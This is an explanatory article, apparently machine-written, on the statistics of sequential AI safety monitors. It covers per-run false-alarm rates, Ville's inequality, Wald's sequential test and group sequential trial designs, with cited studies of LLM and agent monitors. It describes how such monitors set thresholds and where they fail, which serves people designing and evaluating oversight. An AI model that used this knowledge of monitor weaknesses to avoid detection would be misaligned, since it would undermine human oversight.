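# Time-uniform control of false alarms when an AI monitor checks a threshold repeatedly

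## How a sequential monitor works and how its false alarms are counted

A sequential monitor scores a system repeatedly while it runs and raises an alarm the first time a score crosses a threshold. Developers use these monitors to check a language model's text as it appears, or to check the actions of an agent, which is a model that carries out a task through a series of actions such as tool calls and pieces of code. After an alarm, the software can stop the output, hand it to a slower and better checker, or call a person. Each check can catch a harmful or failing output early, but it can also raise a false alarm and interrupt a harmless one, and this risk builds up over a long output. Time-uniform control of false alarms uses statistical methods to bound the chance that a monitor ever raises a false alarm across all its checks.

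### The alarm rule

Call one check a look, and one complete monitored sequence a run. A run may be a single response, a conversation or an agent's whole task. At look $t$ the monitor turns everything the system has produced so far into a number $s_t$, with higher numbers for more suspicious output. The developer fixes a threshold $c$ beforehand. The alarm sounds at the first crossing,

$$T=\min\{t : s_t > c\},$$

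and stays silent if no score in the run passes $c$. Statisticians call this a stopping rule: the decision to act at look $t$ depends only on what has happened up to look $t$.

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, study this monitor with the sign reversed. Their score, usually produced by a separate model, estimates how likely the output is to be safe, and the alarm sounds when the score first falls below the threshold. The monitor may check the score after each token (a word or piece of a word), each reasoning step or each whole reply. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) applies the same rule to robots, with a score computed from the robot's observations and actions so far.

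At least one score in a run crosses the threshold if and only if the run's highest score does. A probe that reads a whole response and reports its maximum token score is therefore equivalent to a monitor that checks each token's score against the threshold. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) describes how a single alarming keyword can decide such a probe's verdict on an otherwise benign exchange.

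The null hypothesis is that nothing is wrong with the run, so every alarm raised under it is a false alarm. A missed detection is the opposite error, in which the monitor raises no alarm on a run where something is wrong. The monitor's power is the share of unsafe runs that it flags. Studies define "nothing wrong" differently, and the definition determines which alarms count as false. In *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025), the null hypothesis is that the agent's final output is correct. If an agent makes a mistake at step 3, notices it, and still reaches the right answer, the run counts as safe and an alarm at step 3 counts as false.

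Developers usually choose the threshold with a calibration set of labelled runs collected before deployment. The simplest method is to record the highest score in each safe run and set the threshold above all but, say, 5% of those maxima. Using each run's maximum accounts for repeated checks, but not for differences between deployment and the calibration data. *RESCUE* (2026) reports that one robot monitor with a 5% false-alarm target on validation data later flagged 26.5% of the successful runs. The paper attributes this to a threshold that transferred badly, a problem that can occur even with a single check.

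### The rate per look and the rate per run

The per-look false-positive rate is the chance that a single look flags a safe run. The per-run false-alarm rate is the chance that at least one look flags a safe run. Testing a classifier on isolated passages measures the per-look rate, but users care about the per-run rate because a single false alarm can break off a harmless conversation. Schirmer et al. and *Progress Probes $P^2$* both define their false-alarm rates over the whole run.

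Write $a$ for the per-look rate and suppose every safe run has $n$ looks. The run escapes only if all $n$ looks stay quiet. If the looks are independent, that happens with probability $(1-a)^n$, so

$$\text{per-run false-alarm rate} = 1-(1-a)^n .$$

With $a$ at 1% and 100 looks, $0.99^{100}$ is about 0.37, and the monitor flags 63% of safe runs. (The formula needs slightly less than independence. It is enough that each look flags 1% of the safe runs that all earlier looks have let through.)

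Real scores are seldom independent from one look to the next, because consecutive looks share most of their text. Sadhuka and colleagues caution that a verifier's scores within one run are generally not independent samples. If a harmless conversation about poisons looks suspicious at look 10, it probably still does at look 11, so threshold crossings are concentrated in a few runs. In the extreme case, all 100 looks agree and the false alarm rate per run is just 1%. Repeated looks at accumulating data, the subject of a statistical literature from 1952 to 1983, fall between this extreme and full independence.

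Dependence between looks can also push the false alarm rate above what the formula gives. Suppose every safe run contains exactly one spurious spike, at a random position among its 100 looks. The monitor then flags every safe run, even though each look flags only 1% of them. Isolated spikes also cause problems in practice. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), which scores a response after every token, cites them as the reason a single threshold is not enough.

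A bound that holds under any dependence comes from counting. Let the monitor keep looking after its first crossing, and count all the crossings in a safe run. Their expected number is $na$ whatever the dependence, because expectations add. The chance of at least one crossing cannot exceed the expected number of crossings, so

$$\text{per-run false-alarm rate} \le na .$$

By the union bound, the per-run false alarm rate is at most $na$. The exact rate is $na$ divided by the average number of crossings among safe runs that have any, so the bound is twenty times too high when those runs average twenty crossings.

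The table compares the two calculations for a per-look rate of 1%. Its rows for 16 and 160 looks are based on *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), whose test responses average 160 tokens in 16 sentence-sized chunks. On a response of that length, a guard looks once if it runs only at the end, 16 times if it runs after each chunk, and 160 times if it runs after each token.

| Looks per run | Per-run rate if looks are independent | Union bound |
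|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 16 | 14.9% | 16% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 100% |
| 160 | 80.0% | 100% (no information) |

Developers mostly use the union bound to divide a false-alarm budget for the whole run among the individual looks. A budget of 5% per run over 100 looks leaves 0.05% per look. If the looks are independent, the monitor flags 4.9% of safe runs, almost the full budget. If all looks in a run give the same result, it flags only 0.05%, a hundredth of the budget, and the needlessly strict threshold reduces power. Much of the later theory is an attempt to recover that power.

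Reports also use the term "false alarms" for a third number, the share of alarms that fall on safe runs. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) reports a share of 39.4% to 57.9% for agent monitors. This share can be high even when a monitor flags few safe runs, because it also depends on how rare unsafe runs are. With 10 unsafe runs in 1,000, a monitor with 90% power and a 5% per-run false-alarm rate raises about 50 false alarms and 9 true ones, so roughly 85% of its alarms are false.

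### A measured case: physics solutions read step by step

Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, measured per-run rates for monitors that read reasoning traces, the written-out working of a language model. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions, in numbered steps, which gave 237 traces. Physicists annotated 174 of them, two language models argued over the labels for all 237, and the lead author settled disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label. The safe runs are the 130 traces with a right answer and no false step.

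Eight language models served as monitors. In one condition, a monitor read the problem and the complete trace and gave a single verdict. In the stepwise condition, it judged each step in a separate call, with later steps hidden, and said whether that step introduced the first genuine error. A positive verdict at any step flagged the whole trace. The monitor saw no reference answer in either condition.

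Stepwise specificity, the share of clean traces that a monitor does not flag, ranged from 0.178 for DeepSeek V4 Flash to 0.967 for Fable 5, which means per-run false-alarm rates of about 82% and about 3%. DeepSeek V4 Flash also identified the right step in only 28% of the traces that contained an error. Yeadon and colleagues conclude that a monitor like this could not act as a selective gate on a live process without substantial calibration or aggregation.

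Compounding over repeated looks, $1-(1-a)^n$, does not seem to explain the 82%, because false alarm rates were similar when the monitors gave a single verdict. Looking once at the complete trace, DeepSeek V4 Flash flagged 92% of the clean traces and Fable 5 about 4%, and both raised slightly fewer false alarms with many looks. Mean specificity across the panel also barely changed. It was 0.655 for the single verdicts and about 0.65 for the stepwise ones, as implied by their averages for balanced accuracy (0.614) and missed errors (0.422).

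The likely reason is that the stepwise condition changed the question as well as the number of looks. "Is this step the first mistake?" is narrower than "is there a mistake anywhere?" and can have a much lower false-positive rate. The stepwise prompt also included an instruction to assume that someone had already checked the earlier steps. On a ten-step trace with independent looks, 82% per run would correspond to about 16% per step, and Fable 5's 3% to about 0.3%. Yeadon and colleagues caution that the stepwise condition hides later context, splits up the trace and increases the number of decisions all at once. The experiment therefore shows how far per-run rates differ between monitors under the union rule, but it cannot measure how much repeated looking adds to those rates.

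### Three places where looks repeat

Within a run, the monitor looks after each token, sentence, step or reply. Yu and colleagues report a streaming false-positive rate, which counts a safe response as a false positive if the guard flags it at any point in the stream. The number of looks, $n$, depends on the length of the output, so at a fixed per-look false-alarm rate, a long safe response is more likely to set off the alarm than a short one.

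In a deployment, the monitor looks after each batch of outputs, and the run is the whole monitoring period. GLIDE's *Monitors*, a documentation page for a Python library, describes a team that labels a fresh batch every week and checks whether the error rate has passed a level fixed in advance. The null hypothesis is that it has not. If each weekly check has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the batches are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm within a year is 93%. GLIDE gives the formula for this figure without mentioning independence, which is a reasonable assumption for separate fresh batches but would fail for a running average over all of them. Deployments also often have no planned end, and a fixed false-alarm rate per look then makes a false alarm practically certain eventually. One solution is to count false alarms per time window instead of over the whole deployment.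 *Sequential Control of False Positives in Online Change Point Detection* (2026) bounds the chance of a false alarm within any window of, for example, 30 days.

The third place is the evaluation of a monitor, which is easy to overlook. Labels cost money and arrive one at a time, so an evaluator is inclined to recompute the result after each label and stop once it looks conclusive. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) notes that a test designed for a fixed sample size rejects the null hypothesis too often if the evaluator does this.

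Experiments on model evaluation isolate the effect of repeated looks much better than the physics traces do. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) simulated six equally good models on 2,000 test items and checked for differences at a nominal error rate of 5%. With a single planned look, two standard methods wrongly found a difference in 3.3% and 3.6% of simulations. When only the number of looks changed, to 200, the figures rose to 30% and 51%. Both are far below the roughly 99.9% that the independence formula would predict from the single-look rates, because each look reuses all the data from the previous one. *AV-AIVAT* (2026) reports a 61% false-positive rate for an ordinary interval that an evaluator checks continuously while agents play a card game. Half of the false claims came within the first 59 hands.

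A bound on false alarms in one of these places does not apply to the others. A guard that flags at most 5% of safe conversations can still raise 500 false alarms in a day of 10,000 safe conversations, and researchers may have stopped the study that certified the 5% when its results happened to look good.

### What a time-uniform guarantee promises

A time-uniform guarantee means that, if nothing is wrong, the chance that the alarm ever sounds is at most the stated level, however many times the monitor checks and whenever it stops. The operator does not have to fix the number of checks in advance, and can stop early because the scores look bad or continue because they are inconclusive. Statisticians also call a procedure with this guarantee anytime-valid.

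The guarantee covers only false alarms, so a monitor that never fires satisfies it, as Sadhuka and colleagues point out. The guarantee also does not give the probability that a particular alarm is true, which depends on how common unsafe runs are.

The union bound alone can give this kind of guarantee if each look gets a smaller share of the false-alarm budget than the one before. For example, look $t$ can get a share of $0.05/(t(t+1))$. These shares add up to 5% over an endless run, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%, however the looks depend on one another. But the hundredth look is then allowed a false-positive rate of only about one in 200,000, so a failure that begins late in a long run must produce an extreme score before the monitor reacts. Methods based on the martingale guarantees of 1939 to 1947 avoid this by accumulating evidence from one look to the next.

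## 1939–1947: Ville's inequality and Wald's sequential test

One way to carry evidence from each look to the next is to track the money of an imaginary gambler who bets against the null hypothesis that nothing is wrong. The gambler starts with one dollar and, before each look, bets on the next output at odds that are fair if the null hypothesis is true. In that case, no betting strategy makes money on average. If the gambler gets rich anyway, the null hypothesis is probably false.

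Shafer, Shen and colleagues (2009), in *Test Martingales, Bayes Factors and p-Values*, trace this idea to the 1939 thesis of the French mathematician Jean Ville, which brought martingales into probability theory. They call the gambler's wealth a test martingale. Write $M_t$ for the wealth after look $t$. It starts at $M_0=1$, it never becomes negative, and under the null hypothesis

$$E[M_t \mid \text{everything up to look } t-1]=M_{t-1}.$$

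The ban on debt is essential because a gambler with unlimited credit could double the stake after every loss and almost surely make a profit. If the odds are worse than fair, expected wealth falls, and statisticians call the gambler's wealth a test supermartingale. The bound below holds whether the odds are fair or worse than fair.

Suppose a deployed model violates some rule in 1% of its outputs if all is well and in 5% if something has gone wrong. A checker reads each output and records whether it is a violation. The gambler bets on the 5% rate by multiplying the wealth at each look by the ratio of the two probabilities:

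- a violation multiplies it by $0.05/0.01=5$;
- a clean output multiplies it by $0.95/0.99\approx0.96$.

These odds are fair at a 1% rate, since $0.01\times5+0.99\times(0.95/0.99)=1$, so the average wealth stays at one dollar. A few lucky runs keep the average at that level, while wealth in a typical run halves about every 28 outputs. At a 5% rate, wealth in a typical run doubles about every 17 outputs.

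After $t$ outputs with $k$ violations the wealth is

$$M_t=5^k\left(\frac{0.95}{0.99}\right)^{t-k}.$$

This is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the whole record is at a 5% rate than at a 1% rate. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022) explain in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* that when the null hypothesis is a single probability distribution, every test martingale is a likelihood ratio of some alternative to the null. If that alternative is true, no other fair bet has a higher expected logarithm of wealth.

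### Ville's inequality

Ville proved that a gambler at fair odds has little chance of ever becoming rich. For any $a$ between 0 and 1, under the null hypothesis,

$$P(M_t\ge 1/a \text{ at some look } t)\le a .$$

A monitor that raises the alarm when the wealth reaches 20 therefore has a per-run false-alarm rate of at most 5%.

To prove it, let $T$ be the first crossing, the first look at which the wealth is at least $1/a$. Pick any horizon $N$ and let the gambler quit at look $T$ or at look $N$, whichever comes first. Whether the gambler is still playing at a given look depends only on earlier looks, and the bet at that look is fair given those earlier looks. Expected wealth therefore does not change from look to look, and the gambler goes home with one dollar on average. In runs that cross by look $N$ the final wealth is at least $1/a$, and in all others it is at least zero, so

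$$1\ \ge\ \frac1a\,P(T\le N).$$

This last step is Markov's inequality. A non-negative quantity with an average of 1 reaches $1/a$ with probability at most $a$. The bound is the same for every $N$, so it also holds for a run that never ends.

Markov's inequality alone would bound the false-positive rate at each look by 5%, and a developer would have to add these bounds across looks, as in the union bound. Stopping at the first crossing avoids the addition because a run has at most one first crossing. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) calls Ville's inequality a time-uniform version of Markov's inequality. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) applies Ville's inequality to monitoring whether a model is well calibrated.

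### Why the bets must be fair given the past

The proof requires each bet to be fair given everything that came before it, but the outputs need not be independent. If the next output violates the rule with probability $p$ given the history so far, the expected multiplier is $5p+(0.95/0.99)(1-p)$, which is at most 1 exactly when $p$ is at most 1%. Outputs may therefore influence one another in any way, as long as the chance of a violation, given the run so far, never exceeds 1%.

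An average violation rate of 1% does not guarantee that the bets are fair. Suppose that nothing is wrong, but that the model never violates the rule in 80% of runs and does so in 5% of outputs in the other 20%, because the runs cover different topics. The average rate across all runs is still 1%. But after a first violation, the run must be in the second group, so the next bet has an expected multiplier of 1.16 instead of 1. If the runs are long enough, the alarm eventually sounds in every run in that group, which makes the false alarm rate 20%, four times the promised rate. A team that has measured only a 1% average on a pooled calibration set has therefore not yet shown that its bets are fair.

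The gambler can also change the bet in response to earlier outputs, provided that each bet is in place before the next output. Ramdas and colleagues credit Wald with suggesting, in passing, that the alternative could be estimated from the data so far. In the example, an estimate from the first 30 outputs could replace the 5% when the gambler bets on output 31. The bet remains fair, because the estimate uses only the past. (Much later work deals with null hypotheses that contain many distributions, through e-processes, and with agent monitors whose likelihood ratios have to be estimated from labelled runs.)

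### The 1%-against-5% monitor in full

A single violation cannot trigger an alarm set at 20, because it brings the wealth to at most 5. Suppose violations occur at outputs 12, 30 and 47. The first eleven clean outputs reduce the wealth to 0.64, and the violation at output 12 raises it to 3.18. The wealth falls to 1.58 by output 29, then rises to 7.88 at output 30. Sixteen more clean outputs reduce it to 4.07, and the violation at output 47 raises it to 20.4, which triggers the alarm.

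Only the number of violations and the number of outputs matter, so the timing of the first two violations makes no difference to the wealth at output 47. For the third violation to raise the alarm at output $n$, the wealth must satisfy

$$125\left(\frac{0.95}{0.99}\right)^{n-3}\ge 20,$$

which means $n-3\le 44.4$ and hence $n\le47$. One output later the wealth would be 19.5. The same calculation gives a deadline for each further violation.

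| Violation | Last output at which it raises the alarm |
|---|---|
| 1st | never |
| 2nd | 7 |
| 3rd | 47 |
| 4th | 87 |
| 5th | 127 |

Each additional violation extends the deadline by 40 outputs, because about 39 clean outputs cancel one violation. The wealth therefore tends to grow only if more than about 2.5% of outputs are violations.

If the outputs are independent and violate the rule at a rate of exactly 1%, direct calculation gives a false-alarm rate of 2.0% over 100 outputs and about 2.9% over an endless run. Raising an alarm at every violation would give a false-alarm rate of 63% over 100 outputs. At a 5% violation rate, the monitor has 69% power over 100 outputs, and the alarm comes after 87 outputs on average.

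The bound on false alarms holds even if the 5% guess is wrong. If the true rate after a failure is 10%, the monitor still works and reacts faster. If it is 2%, the wealth drifts towards zero and the alarm will probably never sound. A more extreme guess can lose everything at once. A gambler who stakes all their wealth on each output being a violation is left with zero at the first clean output, and no later evidence can restore it. Ramdas and colleagues insist on bets that avoid this.

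The wealth can also fall after an alarm. If the ten outputs after the alarm at output 47 were clean, it would drop back to 13.5. Shafer and colleagues distinguish the current wealth from its highest value so far, because the highest value exaggerates the evidence against the null hypothesis. The false-alarm bound allows for this, since it covers the highest value in the whole run. A person who reviews the alarm later should still look at the current wealth, which reflects all the outputs since the alarm.

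### Wald's test with two boundaries

Abraham Wald arrived at the same likelihood ratio from a different problem, how to reach a decision with as few observations as possible. A biographical account from the University of St Andrews dates his general formulation to 1943. He published it in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* in 1945 and in a book in 1947. After each observation, Wald's sequential probability ratio test does one of three things:

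- if the likelihood ratio is at least an upper boundary $c_1$, it rejects the null hypothesis;
- if the ratio is at most a lower boundary $c_0$, it accepts the null hypothesis;
- otherwise it takes another observation.

Let $a'$ be the test's actual false-alarm rate and $b'$ its actual rate of missed detections. Any record that ends at the upper boundary is at least $c_1$ times as probable under the alternative as under the null hypothesis. Adding up all such records gives $1-b'\ge c_1a'$. The same argument at the lower boundary gives $b'\le c_0(1-a')$. Wald treated both as equalities, which is correct if the ratio always lands exactly on a boundary. For target rates $a$ and $b$ he obtained

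$$c_1=\frac{1-b}{a},\qquad c_0=\frac{b}{1-a}.$$

With targets of 5% false alarms and 10% missed detections, the boundaries are 18 and about 0.105. In the example, the third violation now raises the alarm if it occurs by output 49. If the first 55 outputs are all clean, the test ends with the verdict that all is well.

Wald's boundaries do not strictly guarantee the two targets. Fischer and Ramdas (2024), in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot*, list the guarantees that do hold: a false-alarm rate of at most $a/(1-b)$, a missed-detection rate of at most $b/(1-a)$, and a sum of at most $a+b$. Here those limits are 5.6%, 10.5% and 15%, so at most one of the two rates can exceed its target. Boundaries of $1/a$ and $b$, here 20 and 0.1, keep both rates within their targets but require somewhat more observations.

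Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no test with error rates at least as low as those of Wald's test needs fewer observations on average, under either hypothesis. In the example, a test with a fixed sample size needs 132 outputs to meet the 5% and 10% targets. Wald's test needs roughly 70 on average if the violation rate is 5%, and roughly 85 if it is 1%. The theorem applies only to independent observations at one of two known rates. Its comparison also uses the error rates that Wald's test actually has, which are seldom exactly the ones the user asked for.

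The lower boundary is of little use in deployment monitoring, because accepting the null hypothesis ends the monitoring while the model is still running. If $b$ is set to zero, the lower boundary vanishes and the upper one becomes $1/a$, the alarm threshold from Ville's inequality. *A composite generalization of Ville's martingale theorem using e-processes* (2022) notes that both methods use a non-negative statistic that is a martingale under the null hypothesis and grows under the alternative. Without the lower boundary, the test is certain to detect a lasting 5% rate eventually. But clean outputs reduce the wealth, and the test must recover that loss before it can raise an alarm. After 100 clean outputs the wealth is only 0.016, so a failure that begins then takes much longer to detect. Statisticians began working on this problem in 1954.

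### Where the unused false-alarm budget goes

The example monitor may raise a false alarm in 5% of endless runs and does so in only 2.9%. An exact account of the difference comes from de la Peña, Klass and colleagues (2026), in *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values*. They keep the terms that the proof of Ville's inequality throws away. For a threshold $c$ and a horizon $N$,

$$1=c\,P(T\le N)+V+D+R .$$

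The left side is the gambler's initial dollar. $V$ is the expected overshoot, which is how far the wealth is above the threshold when it crosses. $D$ is the expected loss from worse-than-fair bets, counted up to the crossing. $R$ is the expected wealth in runs that have not crossed by look $N$. Ville's inequality drops $V$, $D$ and $R$, so it holds with equality only if all three are zero.

In the example with 100 outputs and a violation rate of exactly 1%, $D$ is zero. False alarms account for 40 cents of the gambler's dollar, which, divided by the threshold of 20, gives the 2.0% false-alarm rate. Overshoot accounts for 29 cents, and the remaining 31 cents, $R$, are in runs that have not crossed. For a likelihood ratio, $R$ is also the chance that the monitor misses a true failure, so the power at 100 outputs is 69%. In an endless run, $R$ shrinks to zero and overshoot accounts for 42 cents.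 If the true violation rate is below 1%, the bets are worse than fair and $D$ also accounts for part of the dollar.

Ramdas and colleagues call Ville's inequality "quite tight" in practice and say that statisticians often treat overshoot as a second-order effect. How tight it is depends on the size of the steps. A violation multiplies the wealth by 5, so the wealth can be anywhere between 20 and 100 when the alarm sounds, and it averages about 35 at a false alarm. In Fischer and Ramdas's simulations with normally distributed data, the test likewise became more conservative as the difference between the two hypotheses grew.

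### Thresholds below 1/a

If the chance of crossing the threshold under the null hypothesis can be calculated, a developer can lower the threshold as far as the false-alarm budget allows. In the example, a threshold of 12 gives a false-alarm rate of about 4.9% over an endless run. A second violation then raises the alarm if it occurs by output 19, instead of by output 7, and a third does so if it occurs by output 59, instead of by output 47. At a 5% violation rate, the average time to an alarm falls from 87 outputs to about 75. A developer who is certain to stop after 100 outputs can lower the threshold to 10, which gives a false-alarm rate of 4.8%, but over an endless run the rate at that threshold would exceed 5%.

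De la Peña and colleagues use their identity to extend a calculation up to look $N$ to all later looks. The identity implies that the chance of a crossing after look $N$ is at most $R/c$. The threshold is therefore valid for all looks if $P(T\le N) + R/c$ is no more than 5%, where $P(T\le N)$ is the chance of a crossing by look $N$. They caution that when $P(T\le N)$ and $R$ come from simulations, a formal guarantee must also allow for the simulation error.

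Fischer and Ramdas leave the threshold at $1/a$ and change the bets. At a wealth of 10, a violation would bring the gambler to 50, but 20 is enough to raise the alarm. Their method caps the payout at 20 and reduces the loss from a clean output from 4% of the wealth to 1%, which keeps the bet fair. The modified test never stops later than the original. In their simulations at a 5% level, it used 3.4% to 11.8% fewer observations, and 6.3% to 13.9% fewer when the alternative was estimated during the test. The method requires the distribution of the next multiplier under the null hypothesis, which is known for a fixed violation rate but rarely for the score of a learned classifier.

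Other work requires only partial knowledge of the distribution, and here the difference between one look and many matters again. An e-value is the single-look counterpart of the gambler's wealth, a non-negative number whose expected value under the null hypothesis is at most 1. Blier-Wong and Wang (2024), in *Improved thresholds for e-values*, show that if the e-value's probability density is decreasing or has a single peak, the threshold can be roughly halved, from 20 to about 10. Under similar conditions on the logarithm of the e-value, the threshold can be divided by about 2.7.

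A developer cannot simply apply these lower thresholds to wealth that the monitor checks after every output. Markov's inequality is exact for an e-value that is either zero or exactly $1/a$. Blier-Wong and Wang point out that such a distribution is unlikely in practice, except when a procedure stops an e-process as it reaches $1/a$. A sequential monitor does this, so even if the wealth at each fixed look has a smooth density, the wealth when the monitor stops is concentrated near the threshold.

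Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Improved E-Value Thresholds with Applications to Multiple and Sequential Testing*, instead limit how steeply the density can rise or fall. If its slope is at most $L$, with $L\ge 4/9$, a valid threshold for a single look is

$$\frac1a\left(1-\frac{\sqrt2\,(1-a)^{3/2}}{3\sqrt L}\right).$$

At $a=5\%$ this threshold is 11.3 for $L=1$ and 15.6 for $L=4$. For repeated looks, they use the slope limit to construct a new multiplier for each look, rather than applying the lower threshold to the old wealth. The product of the new multipliers is again a test supermartingale, so Ville's inequality still applies. Neither density condition helps with the 1%-against-5% monitor, because its multiplier takes only two values and therefore has no density.

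## 1952–1983: repeated significance tests and planned looks

Wald's likelihood ratio needs an alternative hypothesis, such as the 5% violation rate in the example. Most experimenters used significance tests, which do without one. A significance test measures how far the data are from what the null hypothesis predicts, and rejects the null hypothesis if the distance is too great. A common version tests whether a mean is zero. If the observations $x_1,x_2,\dots$ are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the test statistic after $n$ observations is

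$$Z_n=\frac{x_1+\dots+x_n}{\sqrt n}.$$

If the mean is zero, $Z_n$ has a standard deviation of 1 for every $n$ and lies outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 with probability 5%. Statisticians call this per-look false-positive rate the nominal significance level. It is the error rate of the whole experiment only if the analyst fixes $n$ in advance and tests once.

Robbins (1952), in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, imagined an unscrupulous experimenter who wants to reject a true null hypothesis and keeps taking observations until $Z_n$ passes the threshold. Robbins pointed out that this is certain to work eventually, however high the threshold. He added that this can happen without deliberate cheating, since the experimenter and the statistician are often the same person.

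### Early looks in clinical trials

Doctors had an ethical reason to look at trial results early. The course text *Sequential methods and trial protocols* explains that convincing evidence may exist long before a trial's planned end, and that until the trial stops, some patients receive a treatment their doctors could have known to be inferior.

The British statistician Peter Armitage came to this problem from wartime work on munitions. In an interview, *The evolution of ways of deciding when clinical trials should stop recruiting* (Armitage, 2013), he recalls sampling batches of products such as fuses, where a small first sample was often enough to judge a batch. He moved to medical statistics in 1947 and reanalysed completed trials as if their organisers had used sequential plans. The plans would have reached the same conclusions with fewer patients. In a typical plan, doctors randomly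 assign the two patients in a pair to different treatments and record which patient does better. They plot these preferences on a chart and stop when the line crosses a boundary or the number of preferences reaches an upper limit.

Such plans suited small trials run by a single investigator. But in large trials across many hospitals, analysts reported periodically to a data monitoring committee, an arrangement that became common in the 1970s. Statisticians therefore developed group sequential designs, which have a handful of looks, each after a new group of patients.

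### How fast false alarms accumulate

Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated in 1969 how much repeated testing raises the chance of a false positive. In their setup, an analyst repeatedly tests all the data collected so far at the nominal 5% level and stops at the first significant result. The table gives the chance of at least one false positive for a normal mean with equally spaced looks. The last column gives the chance if the $n$ looks were independent, $1-0.95^n$.

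| Looks | Repeated test on accumulating data | Independent looks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 14% | 23% |
| 10 | 19% | 40% |
| 20 | 25% | 64% |
| 50 | 32% | 92% |
| 100 | 37% | 99% |

Ludbrook (2003), in *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation*, reprints the 1969 figures for 10 to 100 looks. Skovlund (1998), in *Interim Analyses of Survival Data in Cancer Clinical Trials*, found a false-alarm rate of about 14% with five looks in 10,000 simulated trials comparing patients' survival times.

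Yes-or-no data produce fewer false positives because they cannot reach significance at the first few looks. If the two treatments are equally good, five preferences in a row for the same one have a probability of 6.25%, so a 5% test cannot raise a false alarm before the sixth pair. Ludbrook's false-positive rates for such data are 5.5% at 10 looks, 10.7% at 20 and 22.7% at 100. A simulation in the Statistics in Seattle blog post *Weekend at Bernoulli’s* came within a percentage point of all three.

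The false-alarm rate grows more slowly than for independent looks because each look reuses the earlier data. For $m<n$, the correlation between $Z_m$ and $Z_n$ is $\sqrt{m/n}$. It is 0.995 between looks 99 and 100, so these two looks almost always give the same result. Because the correlation depends only on the ratio, it is 0.71 both between looks 50 and 100 and between looks 10 and 20. Each doubling of the data, rather than each look, therefore adds a new chance of a false alarm. About 7% of experiments with no false alarm by look 10 raise one by look 20, and about 8% of those with none by look 50 raise one by look 100.

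At 8% or 9% per doubling, it would take more than a quadrillion looks to reach a 99% chance of a false alarm, compared with 90 if the looks were independent.

### Why a crossing is still certain

Slow growth does not mean that the rate levels off below 100%. Robbins's argument uses the law of the iterated logarithm, a theorem about how far a sum of independent observations strays from its expected value. If the mean is zero, then with probability 1

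$$\limsup_{n\to\infty}\frac{Z_n}{\sqrt{2\ln\ln n}}=1 .$$

$Z_n$ keeps returning to values close to $\sqrt{2\ln\ln n}$, however long the experiment lasts. That curve grows without limit, so $Z_n$ eventually crosses any constant threshold. The curve rises slowly, from about 2.3 at a million observations to about 2.6 at a trillion.

A constant threshold works for the gambler's wealth because the wealth typically shrinks when nothing is wrong, so late crossings become increasingly rare. $Z_n$, however, has the same spread at look 1,000,000 as at look 1, so the chance of a crossing does not fade over time. If a team monitors a deployment without a planned end, raising the constant threshold of a repeated significance test therefore only delays the false alarm.

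Robbins's own remedy was to limit when the experimenter may stop. Suppose the experimenter may stop anywhere between $n_1$ and $n_2$ observations and claims a positive mean if $Z_n$ exceeds $c$. Write $\Phi(c)$ for the probability that a standard normal variable is below $c$, and $\lambda$ for the ratio $n_2/n_1$. Robbins showed that the chance of a false claim is less than

$$\frac{1-\Phi(c)}{1-\Phi\!\left(c\,\dfrac{\sqrt{\lambda}-1}{\sqrt{\lambda-1}}\right)} .$$

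The numerator is the false-positive rate of a single test at $n_2$. The denominator is a lower bound on the chance that an experiment that has crossed the threshold is still above it at $n_2$. With $c=3.09$, a single look has a false-positive rate of 0.1%. If $n_2$ is twice $n_1$, at least a tenth of the experiments that cross are still above the threshold at $n_2$, so at most 1% cross at any point between $n_1$ and $n_2$. If $n_2$ is ten times $n_1$, the bound rises to 7.7%. Robbins noted that the bound is useful only when $n_2/n_1$ is not too large.

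### Pocock's boundary and O'Brien and Fleming's

Group sequential designs set a stricter threshold at each look so that the whole trial's false-positive rate is 5%. Dividing the 5% equally among the looks would keep the rate within 5%, by the union bound, but it ignores the correlation between looks. Ludbrook compares the allowance per look under independence with the allowance based on Armitage and McPherson's calculations. Accounting for the correlation raises the allowance from 1% to 1.6% for five looks, and from about 0.3% to 0.8% for 20 looks.

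Stuart Pocock proposed in 1977 to use the same threshold at every look. For five looks it is 2.41 standard errors, which corresponds to the 1.6% level. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed in 1979 to start with a very strict threshold and relax it as data accumulate. At look $k$ of five, their threshold is

$$2.04\sqrt{5/k}.$$

This gives a constant boundary for the running total of the observations, whereas Pocock's boundary is constant for $Z_n$. The table shows both, along with a third boundary from the error-spending method of Gordon Lan and David DeMets (1983). All three assume five equally spaced looks, a two-sided test and an overall false-positive rate of 5%.

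| Look | Pocock | O'Brien and Fleming | Lan and DeMets, one choice of function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.41 | 4.56 | 4.88 |
| 2 | 2.41 | 3.23 | 3.36 |
| 3 | 2.41 | 2.63 | 2.68 |
| 4 | 2.41 | 2.28 | 2.29 |
| 5 | 2.41 | 2.04 | 2.03 |

Pocock's boundary uses almost a third of the allowed false-alarm probability at the first look. According to the software output in *Group Sequential Methods*, O'Brien and Fleming's boundary uses almost none at the first look and about half at the last. Its final threshold is therefore close to the 1.96 of a single test, and the early looks reduce power very little. In Skovlund's simulations, with enough patients to give a single test 80% power, Pocock's boundary with five looks had only 72%, and a trial needed about 20% more patients to get back to 80%. But Pocock's boundary stops earlier on average when the treatments differ.

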